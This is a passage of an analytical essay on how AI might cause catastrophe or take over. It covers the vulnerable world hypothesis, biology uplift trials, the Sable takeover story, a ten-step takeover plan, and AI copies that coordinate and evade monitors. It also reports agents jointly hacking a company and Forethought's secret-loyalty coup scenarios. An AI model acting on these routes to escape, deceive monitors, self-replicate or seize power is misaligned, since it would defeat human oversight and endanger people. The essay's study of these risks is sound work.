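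Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he would have trouble persuading other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, expelled students and professors would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. Governments could then try to confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people flee the rest, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In his pessimistic version, society breaks up into factions that fight each other with nuclear weapons.

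Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in one or more of three respects:

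- States have only a limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems.
- People have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He calls those few people "the apocalyptic residual". Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting more than a decade. Killing 15 per cent of people today would mean more than a billion deaths, but not extinction.

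The danger depends on how destructive a weapon is as well as how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to release a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He thinks there would be groups willing to do this, because the cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist organisation al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

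His scenario also shows that many people can cause a catastrophe without coordinating. One person with an easy recipe for a hydrogen bomb would struggle to destroy hundreds of cities without getting caught, but hundreds of people might each destroy one, for reasons as varied as hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred million people could make such a weapon and one in a million would use it. There would be a hundred attacks, even if the attackers had never heard of one another. If each weapon instead took a thousand willing helpers to build, those hundred people could not build even one. The need for helpers protects us because people willing to do this are rare.

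Kelly partly anticipates this. He agrees that society could invent something that lets any one person kill thousands, but he expects social pressure to keep anyone from funding and engineering it. That works for projects people can recognise as dangerous in advance. But in Bostrom's story, Szilard makes a discovery in physics without trying to create a weapon for lone individuals, and the cheap bomb follows from it before anyone has had a chance to object.

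Kelly and Bostrom disagree most deeply about whether great destructive power has to be complicated. Kelly thinks it does, and every weapon so far fits his view, but Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky. History can't settle this, because it includes only the technologies already invented, though a long run without a black ball is at least some evidence that they are rare. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups and worries about relying too heavily on government to prevent it. For some black balls, Bostrom's remedy would be constant surveillance of everyone in the world, which would also be valuable to any dictator who gained control of it.

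### How much AI helps small groups now

AI could weaken the protection Kelly describes without inventing a black ball, by supplying knowledge that a small group would otherwise have to get from specialists. Researchers have studied this most closely in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off.

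The AI made no clear difference to whether people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members generally got further through the steps even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

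The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The setting was also easier than real life in some respects, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

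Tests done on a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered.

The gap between the two studies fits the distinction between intelligence and power. An AI can give someone the right answer without giving them the manual skill or judgement to use it. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could check this.

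But the trial tested beginners working alone with models that are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. The members of Bostrom's five-person team could also divide the work and correct one another, which a lone beginner can't do.

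Developers' assessments are more worrying about skilled groups. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic thought a version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

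Anthropic explained the thresholds in its September card for the next version, Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower threshold, as the model has, when it can give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one when it can stand in for experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher threshold.

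These are a company's judgements about its own product, and they rest on tests that stop well short of building a weapon. MCNAIR said in its outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that it knew of no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Still, the higher threshold bears closely on the question Kelly's argument raises. A group that needs a rare expert has to approach one, and the expert is unusually well placed to recognise what the group is doing and report it. If an AI could take the expert's place, the group would no longer include one of the people most likely to stop it, even if it still needed as many people for the physical work.

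### Defenders with AI

In his updated essay, Kelly considers whether cheap superhuman AI could replace the hundreds of people a lone villain would otherwise need. The AI might solve the technical problems of a new weapon and even earn the money to pay for it. Kelly accepts that this may be possible but answers that society could use the same AIs to identify, block and prevent such attacks.

This answer changes his argument. He first claimed that we are safe because a villain needs helpers. He now allows that a villain may not need them, in which case our safety depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Defenders do have large advantages. They far outnumber attackers, have more money and computing power, and can watch the suppliers that an attacker must buy from. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs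 to own a DNA synthesis machine. AI companies can also keep their most capable models behind safeguards, as Anthropic does.

Whether these advantages are enough depends on the weapon. Even if an AI detects a new disease early, people still have to manufacture a vaccine and persuade the public to take it, and Elkus's example of masks suggests they would meet a lot of friction. Some weapons may have no good defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be among them. Attackers could also try many times, and defenders might not survive even one successful attack.

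Kelly's reply also assumes that a human villain is using the AI. If the AI were the attacker, defenders would need other AI systems that reliably helped them against it, but some of their systems might be copies of the attacker.

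## The view that only superhuman ability makes AI a threat to everyone

The arguments from dictators and from helpers both rely on comparing an AI with what people have managed to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, think this is the wrong comparison. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds every person at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their prediction that humanity at war with such an AI would be like "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern ...".

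Defences designed for a dictator might not work against a superintelligence. Infantry in 1825 could defend themselves well against cavalry by packing into a square with their bayonets pointing outwards, but against modern artillery this would only gather them into one target. Similarly, courts, elections and a divided command over the army work against a demagogue because he has to get past them to gain power, and a superintelligence might not have to.

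In the book's story, an AI called Sable secretly copies itself out of its developer's control, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then makes itself far more intelligent, invents microscopic factories that build copies of themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants. It does all this without winning an election or leading an army. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an illustration, because they expect a real superintelligence to find strategies that nobody can anticipate. They also think it could run thousands of times faster than a human mind and copy itself in minutes, which would make it superhuman in speed and number as well as quality.

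According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even Sable would probably need people at first. On the book's website, they suggest that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people into helping it, or simply ask them, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Unlike a dictator, who needs followers for as long as he rules, Sable would need people only until its own machines worked.

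The argument is hard to test because, if nobody can anticipate a superintelligence's methods, nobody can check whether they would work. Nor could anyone design a defence against each one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should not build superintelligence, and they propose an international treaty to shut down the research. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that every obstacle Sable, the AI in their scenario, gets past is also a chance to stop it. Developers could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check everything a more capable AI writes for signs of malice.

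Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, they have shown only that superhuman ability would be enough to endanger everyone. To show that it is also necessary, someone has to explain what a human-level AI could not do.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom tried to say which abilities would matter in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, lists six of them and what an AI could use them for:

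- *Intelligence amplification*: making itself more intelligent.
- *Strategising*: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- *Social manipulation*: winning support and getting people to release it from their control.
- *Hacking*: stealing money, hardware and infrastructure.
- *Technology research*: creating weapons and means of surveillance.
- *Economic productivity*: earning money to spend on a takeover.

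Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that wrote better speeches than any living person would not qualify if the world's politicians, journalists and other AIs could together out-argue it. Hitler had none of Bostrom's six superpowers, and the Allies defeated him.

An AI with one of these abilities might use it to gain the others. If it was excellent at AI research but clumsy with people, it could improve its own social skills. Anyone who watches only for a charismatic AI might therefore overlook a more dangerous one.

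Bostrom also imagined an agent that was patient, careful about existential risks, perfectly coordinated with itself and free of opponents. He thought human intelligence would be enough for such an agent to take over much of the reachable universe. This is a problem for the view that only superhuman ability is dangerous, because it suggests that people are held back mainly by one another. Superhuman ability would then matter for overcoming opponents, and an AI that met no organised opposition could do without it.

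The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence would bring so much more power. Bostrom had argued that people dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in their brains. Davis objected that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compared a supercomputer and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. A member of the reading group suggested that people became powerful more by getting better at passing on knowledge than by becoming individually cleverer. If so, AI could still be dangerous, since an AI can pass on what it knows by copying it.

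### What each outcome requires

The four kinds of catastrophe make different demands on whoever causes them:

| Outcome | What it takes | Whether the attacker still needs people afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-death catastrophe | A weapon that can kill millions, or command of a government that will | Only if the attacker wants to survive or rule |
| Seizure of a state | Soldiers, officials and clerks who obey | Yes, because somebody has to run the country |
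| Disempowerment | Control that no group of people can ever take back | Yes, until machines can do all the necessary work |
| Extinction | A way to kill everyone, including people in remote places | The attacker has to manage without them or die too |

People have already brought about the first two, so an AI could in principle do the same without superhuman ability. A human-level AI might fall short on the last two.

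AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like ours would also destroy itself, because it would depend on people for its electricity and spare parts.

In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described what it would take to escape this dependence. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house its chips. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources to run them. Eventually it would need new science, as the materials it relied on became scarce.

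An AI would not need all of this on the first day. Some people in forum discussions have pointed out that it would only have to be confident of building a chip factory later. One of them imagined robots scavenging solar panels and chips from an empty world. Each new pair of panel and chip would run another human-level AI without an electricity grid. Others expect the power supply to fail within weeks or months, before the robots could replace it. Nobody has shown that today's robots could do even the scavenging.

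The suicide argument also assumes that the AI wants to survive. An AI might not be deterred if it was following a murderous person's orders, or if it could achieve its goal even after being destroyed. It would still need the means to kill everyone, which are hard to get. Researchers at the think tank RAND examined possible means in a May 2025 report, and The Sociable quotes their finding that there was "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, given existing constraints. To use a pathogen, an AI would have to acquire or design it, turn it into a weapon and release it, and even those steps would not be enough. The report's lead author nevertheless concluded in Scientific American that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

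Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that whoever controls a population can kill it with simple technology, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI with permanent control could take as long as it liked. If that is right, disempowering humanity is the difficult step, and causing extinction afterwards may require little extra ability.

AIs could disempower people before building a machine economy. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee pictures people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. He hopes people would not put up with it. The AI would fail if they all stopped work, but to stop together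 they would have to overcome the coordination problem that La Boétie overlooked.

An AI might also keep people's cooperation without threatening anyone. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people, because they already build the data centres, chip factories and power supplies it would want. This is some reassurance about extinction but not about disempowerment, because people could keep building them long after they had lost the ability to stop.

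### If people build the machine economy themselves

A human-level AI that needs people today might not need them later, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate the work those people do. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate everything they do as soon as AI can handle it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, predicts something similar in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He thinks whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain enormous economic and military advantages. Before there are enough robots, superintelligent AIs might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

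If this happened, an AI would need much less ability to survive without people. Sable has to invent its factories, but an AI that arrived after companies had automated the mines, chip plants and power stations would only have to take control of them. Whether a human-level AI could survive without people could therefore depend on when it arrived. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could also come to outnumber us.

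Nobody knows how soon a machine economy might exist. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra says that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come mostly from writing about robots. Six years ago, he saw small delivery robots working well on pavements and expected them to be everywhere soon. They needed no major breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots can dance but have trouble picking something up without crushing it. A robot whose elbow wears out after a week costs too much to replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks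 behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production.

Cotra suspects that robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do, and the brains are improving quickly. She expects companies to train AI on the undocumented parts of chip making because that would be profitable, and later systems to be better at working out unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AIs might do without robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny machines that reproduce themselves. That research would take superhuman scientific ability, which a large robot workforce might not require.

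AIs' need for human labour protects us, and that protection would probably shrink long before it disappeared. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with a small group of coerced or willing people. Lee doubts that the number will fall so far before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a necessary mine in Chile needs a person for one task in a hundred, somebody has to be in Chile. Neither has a measured figure, and Cotra would like somebody to work one out and track it over time.

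### A plan that people could understand

Many readers dismiss the whole Sable story as science fiction because of its microscopic factories. In 2023, a blogger asked what a superintelligence could do without exotic technology. He imagined an AI that was loose on the internet, smarter and much faster than people, able to copy itself, and determined to kill everyone. But it could not improve its own intelligence, make fundamental discoveries or control minds, and people had to be able to understand its plan.

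The plan has ten steps. The AI earns money, pays people to do what it wants, and prevents any other superintelligence from existing. It gathers more power, and the people who notice fail to shut it down. Its human helpers then take control, and the AI automates the infrastructure and kills everyone.

The blogger asked his Twitter followers about each step. Overall, 34 per cent thought the AI would probably succeed, and 49 per cent thought it would not. They were more sceptical that it could prevent rival superintelligences than they were about the earlier steps, with 49 per cent doubting it and 44 per cent expecting it to work. The blogger agreed that the scenario depended mostly on this step, because rivals could otherwise fight back on equal terms.

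This poll shows what his followers believed. They were not estimating ten independent chances, since roughly the same 30 per cent of them rejected each of the last five steps. But the earlier calculation about hurdles also applies to this plan. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of working once the previous ones had worked, all ten would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time.

In the thought experiment, the superintelligence looks much like a dictator. It hires helpers, uses each position it gains to reach the next, and has to defeat its rivals. The blogger thinks people rarely carry out such plans because their attention is limited, they coordinate badly and they fear retaliation. An AI in charge could run hundreds of copies of itself at once, each much faster than a person, which would help with attention and coordination. But the people it hired could still cheat it or report it,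 as Elkus's argument about friction suggests.

A superintelligence therefore differs most from a dictator if it can invent decisive new technology. The blogger worried that his rules would mislead people by making the contest look like a film in which plucky humans win. He expects a real superintelligence to have far better options than the ten-step plan. He may be right, but the case for those options depends on technology that nobody can yet describe in detail.

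### Whether "superhuman" means anything

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks the idea of superintelligence is confused. He complains that people define general intelligence either circularly, as being smarter than humans in every way, or as a magical power to solve any problem. He prefers to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, since a clever strategy for winning a basketball game is a stupid one for losing it. He expects AI to bring "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

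Aaronson, a computer scientist, admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he described what he thought nearly everyone would call superintelligent. His example was an AI that had the same thoughts as Albert Einstein, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then imagined AI versions of other great thinkers, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves, and argued that they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth. If a computer could simulate a brain, such minds would be possible in principle, and building them would be an engineering problem.

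Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was less impressive on quantum physics, and he proposed a world government to address the danger of war. If he had thought faster, he would have given the same political advice sooner. An AI that thought like Einstein at a thousand times the speed might therefore be a poor politician, which would make a takeover harder.

Pinker also argued that speed helps little in a search that grows exponentially. If each added piece of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, searching a thousand times faster gets you only about ten pieces further. Aaronson answered that this missed his point, because the simulated Einstein would have the extra speed in addition to Einstein's talent for ignoring most of the wrong theories.

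Pinker's strongest objection is that science has to wait for experiments. If a share *f* of the time that research takes is spent thinking, and an AI thinks *k* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*].

Thinking a thousand times faster only doubles the pace of research if half the time goes on thinking, and makes it about ten times faster if thinking takes 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to reduce the time spent waiting by using simulations, getting more out of existing data and building faster laboratories first. Kraus accepts that this could speed research up a great deal, but thinks inventing microscopic factories might still be hard, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

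Aaronson's example shows that "superhuman" can have a clear meaning, although his AI is superhuman only in speed and number. Pinker is right that we need to ask what the AI is superhuman at. Bostrom's superpowers partly answer that question, because each is a kind of task at which an AI can be compared with everyone else. Pinker's forecast that AI would consist of separate gadgets now looks less accurate. In January 2026, Cotra described existing AI systems as "pretty general and pretty intelligent", though she denied that they matched people at everything.

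### The years before superhuman AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's critics also object that roughly human-level AI will probably come before superintelligence and change the world in which superintelligence arrives. Kraus finds parts of the Sable story implausible for this reason. Sable's developer does no real safety testing, even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody suspects an AI when Sable launches cyberattacks and a pandemic. In reality, people might by then have lived through job losses, scams and attacks involving weaker AIs, and demanded regulation. There could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them helping to keep watch.

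Human-level AI is unlikely to arrive on a single date, because AI systems reach human ability at different tasks at different times. In her January post, Cotra wrote that AI agents surpassed human experts at one-shot tasks but were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which made them less reliable on long, open-ended projects. Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the leading models, could not run a vending machine at a profit. Companies have released more capable models since, so the gap may have narrowed. The biology studies described earlier similarly found that AI helped novices much more on written questions than at the laboratory bench. Robots remain much further behind people at skilled manual work.

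The order in which AI surpasses people at these tasks may matter more for a takeover than its average ability. An AI that could design a weapon but forgot its plans would be most dangerous when used by a person who could stick to a plan. An AI that could plan for months but had no special scientific ability would be closer to the dictator's case.

The period between near-human AI and superintelligence could be long or short. AI passed the best Go players within a year or two of first beating a professional, but chess programs took decades to go from amateur strength to beating the world champion. In one forum debate, a researcher guessed that three years of near-human AI before superintelligence would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. He gave no calculation, but the extra time would let people use AI to study how to make later systems safe.

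Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker AI would carry over to AI that is able to take over. They compare relying on those lessons to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Someone on their side of the forum debate gave the example of raising a dragon in a city, where no amount of time with the young dragon shows people how it will behave once it is strong enough to burn the city down. If two dozen things change as an AI becomes able to take over, and people notice early signs of 12 and correctly imagine another six, nobody has prepared for the remaining six.

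The researcher replied that a change in circumstances does not always matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To expect failure, we need to know which difference would cause it. One plausible answer is that an AI that wanted power might behave well until it had a real chance to seize it, so tests of weaker AIs would give false reassurance. This is a serious reason to distrust the tests, but only if the weaker AIs already want power and can hide that from their testers.

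A longer wait could also make takeover easier. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the longer AIs take to become smart, the more robots there will be for them to control. People would have more time to learn how to supervise AI, but in that time they could also build the machines that would let an AI keep running without them.

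## The view that copies of AI can take the place of people

A dictator needs followers because he can be in only one place and do only a few things at once. An AI does not have this limit, since anyone with enough computing power can run thousands or millions of copies of it. If those copies could do the work of soldiers, officials and scientists, a takeover might be possible without superhuman intelligence or public support.

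Holden Karnofsky develops this idea in his 2022 post on Cold Takes. He asks readers to assume, without arguing for it, that people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. Each AI in his example can do exactly what a person could do from a computer at home, so the AIs' advantage lies in their number. He compares them to a fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet, as numerous as we are, who attack our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though they could not physically reach us.

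### Several hundred million copies

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, much as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than it costs anyone to use. A company that has just trained a human-level AI therefore has enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and that each copy would need 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is

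10<sup>30</sup> / (10<sup>14</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 320 million.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

This is an early estimate, and both inputs are guesses. They come from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky picked values that fit such an AI arriving around 2036. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. With her central estimate for running a copy and the same training run, there would be about 30 million copies. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies than he assumed, but later.

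One critic calculated that the training run would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of world output that year. If the price of computing halves every two and a half to four years, the run would still cost between $150 billion and $750 billion in 2036.

A commenter on the post suggested a check that doesn't rely on estimates about the brain. A language model needs as much computing to produce a page of text as to train on one, give or take a factor of ten. The computing used for a training run could therefore produce about as much new text as the model trained on. If, to use invented figures, a model trained on ten trillion words and each copy used 100,000 words a day to think and write, that computing would run about 270,000 copies for a year, which is less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's number. The commenter still came to agree that the copies could be a formidable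 group.

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. That is one ten-thousandth of 300 million. The count covers one platform at one company and excludes everything Anthropic's customers run. It also reflects how many agents Anthropic had work for, which may be far fewer than its computers could run. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous, so these agents could not yet replace 30,000 employees.

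Estimates for the near future are much higher. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, calculates that an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Since the copies would never sleep or take holidays, they could do the work of five times as many people. This assumes that AI will by then get as much thinking out of each operation as the human brain does, and nobody knows whether it will.

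### From numbers to power

Karnofsky argues that the first few hundred million copies would soon produce more copies. Some could earn money as programmers or financial traders to rent computers, while others looked for ways to run each copy with less computing. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

Researchers call the wider version of this loop, in which AIs design better AIs, recursive self-improvement (RSI). An early form of it may have begun. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D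 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which adds that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Faster progress does not necessarily mean more copies, because a better model may take more computing power to run.

More workers also help less when the work has to wait for something else. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's new bottleneck is human code review. Anthropic expects some delays to remain even if AIs learn to improve themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives two of the company's examples: it would still take decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and elections would still have to wait until the constitution allows them. An AI that had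 seized power could ignore the constitution and the reviewers, but it would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to find a safe place to run, though he agrees that people could make things harder for them by switching servers off. The AIs might promise human allies good treatment later in return for renting servers now, or trick the company that owns their servers into thinking they were working on its projects. A base with enough weapons and supporters could deter an attack, as many small countries do today.

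Karnofsky thinks strict limits on the number of AIs might not help much. If most of the world's computers were running other things, a single escaped AI could copy itself onto those computers with little competition for the space.

In these plans, the copies could do the mental work of millions of followers, but the AI would still need a few human proxies until it had robots or weapons of its own. The proxies would have to rent the building, sign for the equipment and keep quiet about it.

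### Whether the copies would work together

Three hundred million agents are dangerous only if they act together, which people find hard to do. A political movement has to recruit its members one at a time, train them, and keep them loyal. A new copy of an AI already has the same skills as the others, and the same goals if those come from its training. Copies can exchange long messages in seconds. They may also be good at predicting one another, since each could work out what it would do in the other's place.

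Copies could also be better than people at keeping secrets. A plot with 1,000 human helpers would almost certainly leak, even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If 1,000 copies all respond to the same situation in the same way, either all of them expose the plot or none do, so the chance of exposure stays at 1 per cent. Kelly's argument that a villain needs too many helpers assumes that the helpers make decisions independently.

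In Granovetter's model of crowds, each person joins a revolt only after a certain number of others have joined. Identical copies of an AI would all need the same number. If that number was even one, none would go first, whether there were a hundred copies or a hundred million. But a copy might not need to see the others move if it could expect them to make the same decision at the same moment. Karnofsky thinks AIs planning a revolt would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people often do before a revolution. There might be some warning signs, but the change from peace to fighting could still be quick.

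In practice, copies of the same model have different instructions, files and users. One copy might manage a company's accounts while another audits them, with instructions to catch the first one's mistakes. The two would not necessarily work together against the company just because they are copies. That depends on whether the goals they share from training outweigh the instructions that divide them.

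Similarity is also a weakness, because copies share blind spots. If they wrongly believed that nobody could read their messages, every one of them would give the plan away. Once investigators found a hidden goal in one copy, they would know what to look for in the rest.

AI companies can also watch their agents far more closely than any employer could watch its staff. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an automatic monitor at Anthropic checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second system checks for problems afterwards, including behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

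Monitoring of this kind makes large plots more likely to be caught than small ones. Suppose a monitor had a one in a thousand chance of catching each suspicious action, independently of the others. A plot of 100 such actions would escape notice about 90 per cent of the time, while one of 10,000 would escape less than once in 20,000 attempts. The calculation fails if the agents can find a blind spot in the monitor, because they could then use it 10,000 times. A monitor built from the same model as the agents might be especially likely to have such a blind spot.

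AI agents can organise themselves without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation jointly hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 took part. The other 500 or so did not join in despite this contact. Overpowering a civilisation would also be a much larger project than breaking into one company, and it would take longer and give people many more chances to intervene.

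### Rulers whose soldiers cannot refuse

Copies could also work for a person who wanted to seize power. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Forethought argues that AI able to do their jobs would remove this check, so that a small group, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy.

Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with enough military robots to match those few battalions would not have to persuade any soldiers to join.

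Forethought describes three ways in which a few people could gain this kind of control:

- *Open loyalty*: a head of state insists that military or government AI obey his orders, perhaps during a crisis when nobody has time to argue. If its makers have not settled what it should do when his orders conflict with the law, it may help him break the law.
- *Secret loyalty*: the head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after. Eventually the army buys systems that will obey him instead of its own officers.
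- *Exclusive access*: a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its advantage in strategy, hacking or weapons design against everyone else.

Forethought's scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields, so they assume superhuman ability as well as large numbers. Exclusive access depends on this ability, and secret loyalty probably does too, because somebody has to hide the loyalty from expert auditors. In 2025, Forethought judged that the deception developers could train into AI was basic and easy to discover. Open loyalty requires much less ability, because an AI that serves as a soldier or approves arrest warrants only has to be good enough to replace the person who did that job.

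The check could also weaken long before anyone builds a robot army. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000. Such a company would have 99,900 fewer people who might notice something wrong and object.

After a coup, AI could make the new ruler much harder to remove. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a government needs people to run the country, so they would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also use AI to replace the allies who helped him to power. The tyrant La Boétie described relied on a few close associates and, through them, on thousands of others who profited from his rule. A ruler served by AI might not need to share his gains with anyone. Seizing one state could then disempower the people who live there, and Forethought fears that a country far ahead in AI could do the same to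 the rest of the world.

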